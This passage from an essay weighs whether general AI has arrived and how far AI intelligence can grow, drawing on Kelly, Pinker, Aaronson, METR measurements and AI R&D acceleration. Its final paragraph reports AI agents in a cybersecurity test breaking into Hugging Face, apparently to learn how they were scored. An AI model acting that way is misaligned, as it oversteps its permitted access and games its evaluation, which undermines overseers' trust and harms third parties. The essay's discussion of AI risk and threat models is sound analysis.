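Domain scores also don't show unevenness within a domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

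The pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right. If its errors are random and independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. If the model instead always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 5% of the total, asking again doesn't help, and a person whose work consists only of such questions never gets a right answer.

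People have gaps too, but they can often say where those gaps are. A reader of the philosophy site Daily Nous made this point about philosophy professors, who can say roughly which topics they are unsure of. Some of a language model's errors are easy to predict, such as GPT-5 forgetting yesterday's conversation, so the reader went too far in thinking them completely unpredictable. But users do find it hard to predict errors within a subject that a model generally handles well, so they have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of a tool with a wide range.

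### Kelly's essays of 2025 and 2026

Kelly has kept his theory of intelligence but has become much more impressed by the machines. In The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), which he wrote in late 2024, he repeats that intelligence is "multidimensional, a radiation" rather than a ladder, and that human minds occupy a tiny spot at the edge of a galaxy of possible minds. He expects hundreds of AI species for specialised jobs such as driving or diagnosing illness, but he also expects commercial AIs to become complicated systems that each contain dozens of types of AI. A product that combined dozens of types would probably be general-purpose, although he said in 2017 that no AI would be.

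Kelly goes further in *Three Modes of Cognition*, which he wrote for The Technium in early 2026. He divides humanlike intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense, and continuous memory and learning. He says language models have the first, and that their book-smartness already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". They can use it to answer questions, do research, work out intellectual problems and accomplish digital tasks. That range is wide enough that Kelly is now describing a general-purpose AI, though he doesn't call it one.

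A system with only one of Kelly's three modes, knowledge reasoning, can still be very broad if that mode covers law, chemistry and programming. Kelly listed 49 cognitive elements in an earlier essay, and the difference between 49 and 3 comes mostly from how finely he divides the same abilities. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a system can do.

Kelly thinks language models lack the other two modes. One is world sense, which means knowing how objects behave in space and time, for example that they don't vanish when they go out of sight. He thinks Waymo's cars, which he says drive better than people, have some world sense, and that robots are scarce because it is hard to build more of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) largely supports this view. It reports that some video-generating models are beginning to learn how the physical world works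 and that driverless cars have reached mass deployment, but that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. So machines have some world sense, but the best examples are specialised systems such as Waymo's cars, which can't also write a contract, as a human driver could.

Kelly's claim about learning needs more qualification. He wrote that AI agents "never learn from their mistakes" and called this a major reason they had not replaced human workers. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out unfamiliar games. Earlier leading models had scored about 1%. Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of a game to help it. When OpenAI ran it with software that improved its memory, it scored 99.9%.

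That is learning by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't last. According to Forrester, what Astra learns disappears when the run ends, and today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months as a colleague would. Kelly is right that models don't accumulate experience as people do, though he is wrong that they never learn from mistakes. He also exaggerates in saying that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation, since it can save notes about a user and consult them later. Such notes can record a name or a preferred format, but they are a poor substitute for years of practice at a job.

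Lasting memory may also weaken other abilities. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that cognitive abilities can be in tension with one another. Young children's minds change quickly, which makes them fast learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines and concludes that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". But four-year-olds and forty-year-olds can both do many kinds of things, so a tension between two abilities is a reason to expect uneven abilities rather than a narrow range of them.

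Kelly still doubts that one AI will do everything. In October 2026, RSS Parrot's feed of his blog, *The Technium*, listed his essay "Swarm Intelligence", which imagines the world in fifty years. He thinks a swarm of AIs is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky", which he says most people expect. He could be right even if every AI in the swarm were general-purpose, just as a city's residents can each do many things without any one of them being all-powerful.

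### Has AGI arrived?

At about the time Kelly was listing what language models lacked, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They judge AGI against an individual human. Johnson reports for the University of California, San Diego, that they consider it unfair to require a machine to know everything or solve every problem, since no person can. They also deny that AGI has to work like a brain or exceed human ability.

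Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasoning competently about practical matters. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best language models of early 2026 had passed the first two. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reached the same conclusion, writing that with language models "generality has been achieved", because every earlier landmark system, from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, had a particular purpose.

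Some critics think Chen's group changed its definition partway through. The group begins with the usual idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that the group later dismisses tasks involving the body as an "anthropocentric bias". Story finds this puzzling, because the group's own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the group slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. This is a fair criticism of the group's argument for AGI, but it doesn't affect the weaker conclusion that language models are broadly competent, since the evidence in the first two tiers supports that under either definition.

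Their treatment of learning has a related weakness. Language models need far more examples than children do, and Chen's group replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of a skill both players already have, but an employer filling a new job is also paying for the ability to learn quickly. A model that has to start learning the job again each morning lacks an ability that ordinary workers have.

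Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that success on tests is weak evidence of flexible competence. In an experiment they describe, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident verdicts. The paper also says that AGI originally meant robust competence in many environments, reliable performance in new situations and the autonomous pursuit of goals, and that current systems fall short on all three.

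Part of this case is already out of date. Proofs of minor open problems were offered as evidence that models only search and recombine known techniques, but AI has since solved much harder mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken the claim that models can't cope with novelty, although games are more orderly than office work. The experiment on news sources is more persuasive because it concerns judgement under uncertainty, which matters in almost every profession.

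Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Hendrycks and colleagues in support of their definition, though their own is stricter. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Hendrycks's ten-domain definition tests coverage of many domains but does not require transfer to new conditions or autonomous agency. A model could therefore score 100% on it and still fail Quattrociocchi's standard. Marcus is an author of both the Hendrycks and Quattrociocchi papers.

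Another objection is that behaviour can't establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible input would pass any written test without being intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, which identifies minds by what they do. If Maudlin is right, Chen's group needs evidence about how language models work. But the EU's definition of general-purpose AI concerns only performance, so a table that could translate, write programs and draft contracts would meet it even if it understood nothing.

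The argument resumed in September, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared after the release of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to the research and consulting firm Forrester, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester itself accepted Huang's conclusion, based on criteria it had published in 2025. But the first of its four stages of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, so meeting that standard shows little about generality.

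A more demanding test is whether an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Todd applied this test to models of early 2026 in *Do we already have AGI?* and found that they clearly failed. Todd considers them superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and doubts that better software around the model would close every gap, because the model itself lacks some of the skills. Such software raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, which suggests that it can close at least some gaps. Todd's verdict still held in November, at least for Epoch's own work, where no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

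### When a gap makes a system less general

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived mostly because they set different standards, and a gap in ability that matters under one standard may not matter under another. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe difficulty forming new memories. Duffy doesn't think such a deficit stops someone from being generally intelligent. A translator who developed the syndrome might still do many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, checking a sum and discussing a novel, but could no longer manage a project that lasted for months and would be unable to do most jobs.

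*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence consists mainly of brittle expertise in particular domains. If so, a machine made of millions of specialised modules, an "archipelago of experts", should count as AGI. The argument usefully corrects the idea that people are equally good at everything. But people can usually acquire new expertise when they need it, while current models need further training to gain lasting expertise in a new area.

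Gaps reduce the range of tasks a system can do, because most tasks need several abilities at once. Suppose each task draws on three of Hendrycks's ten domains, chosen at random, and a zero in any of them means failure. GPT-4, which scores zero in four domains, would fail at least 83% of the tasks. GPT-5, which scores zero in one, would fail at least 30%. Real tasks are less random than this, and a gap in reading would affect far more of them than a gap in telling musical notes apart. Many office jobs can also be broken into pieces that rely mainly on reading, writing and reasoning, where GPT-5 is strong.

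Unevenness counts against a system being general-purpose only if it leaves too few tasks that the system can do competently. Today's language models can do far more than enough, so their unevenness doesn't support the claim that there is no general-purpose AI. It does count against the idea that they match people at everything. Kelly's more modest forecast, that no single AI would do everything better than people, is still correct at the end of 2026. Even a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra loses what it has learned at the end of each run, and robots still struggle in unfamiliar places.

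## Is there a limit to how intelligent AI can become?

Kelly and Pinker's remaining claim, that intelligence cannot increase without limit, can mean that no mind could be infinitely intelligent, that intelligence has a ceiling and people are already close to it, or that AI will improve slowly, wherever the ceiling is. Kelly suggests all three within a few paragraphs, but each needs its own evidence. Almost everyone, including Bostrom, accepts that intelligence is finite. A ceiling near the human level would rule out superintelligence, while slow progress would only delay it.

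### Speed is finite too

Kelly reasons that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason probably is too. Some of his examples are doubtful, since cosmologists don't know whether space is infinite, but his conclusion is sensible because any brain or computer contains a finite amount of matter and uses a finite amount of energy. On The Technium he then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" His list of finite quantities can't answer that question, because knowing that a limit exists isn't enough to locate it.

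A reader of Erik Hoel's essay against superintelligence, on The Intrinsic Perspective, made this point by comparing intelligence with speed. Machines can be much faster than people even though nothing can travel faster than light. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached 192 kilometres per second, which is 16,000 times faster and still less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

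Hoel's argument resembles Kelly's about tradeoffs. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, because it would have to survive heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas, and Hoel thinks minds face the same constraint. That rules out a mind that is perfect at everything, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't have to be perfect at everything. The same reader replied that there may well be a boundary where any gain in one ability means a loss in another, but that humans could be far short of it. Hoel has since added a note that he now expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though not a genie.

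Kelly's own examples of calculators and search engines are also evidence against the idea that human intelligence is the limit, because they outperform people at arithmetic and memory. People could be at the limit only in abilities that machines had not matched by 2017, such as original reasoning.

### New theorems and an exact limit

Mathematics now provides the clearest evidence that people are not at the limit of reasoning either. In a 2022 comment under his first exchange with Pinker, Aaronson imagined AIs that had only narrow goals, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but outperformed the best people at each one. In November 2026, AI helped to prove that hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the positions of the prime numbers.

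A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Its models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

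The models proved these theorems in days, after the best specialists had failed to do so in decades. Mathematicians may have proved them eventually, so the models may be faster than people without being able to reason any further. Current models also have limits. In October OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

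Another of OpenAI's results establishes a limit that applies to every possible mind. The method taught in schools for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) reports an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, which can be large, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 1 trillion steps with an exponent of 3, 3 billion with 2.37, 1 billion with 9/4 and 100 million with 2.

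| Exponent | Status | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 1 trillion |
| 2.37 | Best known before 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | Proved to be the minimum | 1 billion |
| 2 | Minimum that many researchers expected | 100 million |

No general method with an exponent of 2.2 exists, so no intelligence can find one. Kelly is therefore right that reason has limits. But an AI reached this limit, which researchers had not reached after half a century.

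How close people are to the limit depends on the problem. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one. At chess, the best programs are far ahead of the world champion and may still be some way from perfect play. If intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly says, there is no reason why human ability should be the ceiling on all of them.

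### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker objects that nobody has said what a superintelligence would have more of. In their first exchange, Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition and offered an example instead. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

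Such an AI could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, provided that thinking is a kind of computation, which Pinker accepts. Aaronson wanted one clear case of superintelligence, so that only a question of engineering would remain. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He then added AI versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all sped up and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves, and asked whether they would not soon be the main intellectual force on Earth.

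Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". For example, Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing views like these in seconds instead of years. He saw brilliance as a system engineered to do particular things in particular ways, so he thought running it faster wouldn't make it good at anything else.

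He also argued that speed is of little use in a search through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. There are 2ⁿ candidate theories that are *n* bits long, so each extra bit doubles the work. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a mind a thousand times faster could search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Looking in the right part of the space matters more, and that depends more on the quality of a mind than on its speed.

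Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His AI was a sped-up copy of Einstein, so it was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. Pinker's calculation applies to a machine that tries theories one by one, which Einstein didn't do. Aaronson accepted that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in one lifetime, but considered this a radical position that needed an argument.

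In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. The likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. Einstein was not a thousand times more intelligent than such a person, and might not even have had a higher IQ, so speed and genius seem to be different things. Davis thought that a faster Einstein would have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day, but that nobody could be confident about what would have come after general relativity.

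Aaronson's example shows that a machine could discover far more in a year than any person could, without having any new kind of ability. This refutes the claim that a machine can't achieve more than a human in a given time. The example can't show how much further speed alone would take a mind, and Davis is right that this depends on what the mind can do at its normal speed. Pinker's point about politics doesn't affect the example much, because an AI that was a thousand times faster at physics and hopeless at diplomacy would still transform physics.

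### When experiments set the pace

Pinker also objected that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at their own rate. Kelly had raised the same objection in 2017, arguing that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He argued that simulations wouldn't remove the need for experiments, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check against reality that the missing details don't matter.

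On Walker's podcast, Pinker said that knowledge would be the "rate limiting step" for a runaway AI. Deutsch, who disagrees with Pinker about whether AGI makes sense, agreed on this point. He said that an AI could improve its own hardware only by doing science, and that the experiments would take time no matter how fast the AI thought. He called the runaway part one of the least plausible parts of the scenario.

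A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and a machine thinks *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast (*s* = 1,000) but experiments take as long as before. If a project's time was split equally between thinking and experiments, the project becomes only about twice as fast. If thinking took up 90% of the time, it becomes about 10 times as fast, and at 99%, about 91 times as fast. Kelly, Pinker and Deutsch are therefore right that experiments can limit the progress of even a very fast mind.

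But the formula assumes that a better mind needs the same experiments. If it chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project that was twice as fast would be four times as fast. Sometimes the evidence already exists, and nobody has yet worked out what follows from it. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's commenters, dates the theoretical basis of special relativity to 1862, when classical electromagnetism was in place, 43 years before Einstein published the theory.

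The bottleneck also varies between fields. Mathematical research doesn't require a laboratory, which helps explain why AI has progressed so rapidly in mathematics, while the trial of a drug for ageing could take decades. Kelly allows for some of this, since he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that discovery will be instant.

AI research is somewhere in between. Deutsch was thinking of hardware, but researchers also improve AI by finding better training methods for the chips they already have. Testing these methods takes a great deal of computing power, but a training run takes hours or weeks, and researchers don't have to build a collider first. Hoel quotes a different objection from the writer Ted Chiang, who pointed out that nobody with an IQ of 160 has ever raised another person's from 70 to 100. Hoel doesn't find this convincing. The comparison is weak because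 people can't redesign one another's brains, while engineers regularly redesign and retrain language models.

### What has to double?

In 2017 Kelly wrote that he had found no evidence that AI was doubling in power at any regular interval, and that only the resources going into it were growing exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had told him that AI improves one level at a time and that each new level takes exponentially more computation. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly said on Aaronson's blog in 2022 that a model ten times bigger is usually somewhat better, but not ten times better.

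Whether AI is growing exponentially depends on how one measures it. To say that something has doubled, one needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope, but a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Many AI scores are like Celsius temperatures in this respect. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, each year under the Elo formula. Both the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially and Kelly's denial of it therefore have no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

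METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures some tasks on a scale with meaningful ratios, hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt over a hundred software tasks, and METR records how long they take. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human work, although models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

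On this measure, AI doubles at fairly regular intervals. An exponential curve fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a newer estimate, from early 2026, of a tenfold increase each year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The same article predicted that growth would slow once companies used a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

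METR extended the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The older tasks had already become unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

Twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the intelligence, however. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations,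 none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly's claim that no doubling exists is wrong for one important kind of work, but nobody has a comparable measure for intelligence as a whole.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The rapid climb along the line that Bostrom describes depends on AI improving AI. The best evidence on this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

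Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If the 1.9 and 80% estimates are both right, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

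A comparison of two rates doesn't need a true zero. A room can warm twice as fast in the second hour as in the first, even when measured in Celsius, which has no true zero. But every degree has to represent the same amount of warming, and it's hard to know whether a point at the top of a capabilities index represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR also notes that models are approaching full marks on more and more of the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

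How steady progress looks also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. That interpretation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In rough terms,

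growth in capabilities = growth in training compute + growth in the efficiency of algorithms

If growth in compute stays the same, the second term has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates that it has to increase by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

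These are assumptions more than measurements, but they quantify Pinker's argument. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times faster has made progress only twice as fast, largely because experiments need computing power. But the pace would still have doubled despite that bottleneck, so the estimate gives little support to the view that bottlenecks will keep progress slow. Cotra warns that if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

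Smaller tests show that AI helps researchers but can't yet replace them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in all eight. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a new training method by themselves. The best result was only 15% of the improvement that a recent human invention had produced, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. METR (2026) also tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

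By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

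In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors. The two statements may both be true. His remark came several weeks and several models later, and AI can contribute a great deal to research without speeding it up if the problems are also becoming harder. But he gave no figures, so his remark is weaker evidence than either assessment.

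In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to progress rapidly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend largely on human and organisational change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and METR's two tests of judgement support this. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. The evidence so far fits both their view and Cotra's, because nobody knows how far gains on checkable tasks will carry over to matters of judgement such as choosing research questions.

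A system's breadth is a poor guide to how intelligent AI can become. A model could be competent at a thousand kinds of office work and never surpass the best person at any of them, while chess programs surpassed people long ago and can't do anything else. Breadth also doesn't determine how fast a model's successors will improve. It matters to the pace of research mainly because research takes several abilities. A system that codes very well but chooses poor experiments still needs a person to choose them.

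### What the case for AI risk needs

Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as one quantity, but his account in *Superintelligence* of how an AI could become dangerous lists six abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. An AI that was far ahead of people at several of these could be a threat even if it was bad at poetry. This doesn't depend on combining the abilities into one score, and it could be true even if each ability had a limit, as long as the limits were well above the human level.

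A dangerous AI would also need goals that conflict with what people want, but Aaronson argued in reply to Pinker that it would not need a lust for domination. People have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them.

AI companies likewise set their safety thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. As Cotra summarises it, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for research when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. This test needs some measure of overall progress, but only to compare language models with their predecessors, not with animals.

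In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Crossing a threshold is not itself a disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

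The pace of improvement still matters a great deal. If AI passes from the village idiot to beyond Ed Witten in "a few moments", as Bostrom once put it, people will have no time to notice a problem and correct it. If it takes decades, they can test each generation of models, restrict the dangerous ones and repair the damage from smaller failures. Kelly and Pinker's argument about experiments is a reason to expect slower progress than Bostrom's phrase suggests, but the evidence from Anthropic is a reason to expect faster progress than Kelly and Pinker did.

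Critics can also reply that an AI's abilities don't determine what people will let it do. Pinker told Deutsch that AIs would be better as tools than as agents, and he wrote to Aaronson that the real dangers, such as mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, will each need a different mix of policies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for reformed institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the situation "doesn't look good", writes that governments could stop the laboratories, the laboratories could stop voluntarily, or unexpected bottlenecks could appear.

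Bottlenecks protect against some dangers more than others. A new drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly an AI designs it, and a factory takes time to build, but a cyberattack requires neither trials nor construction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored, according to METR's investigation that August. The agents didn't need unlimited intelligence or slow experiments to do this.
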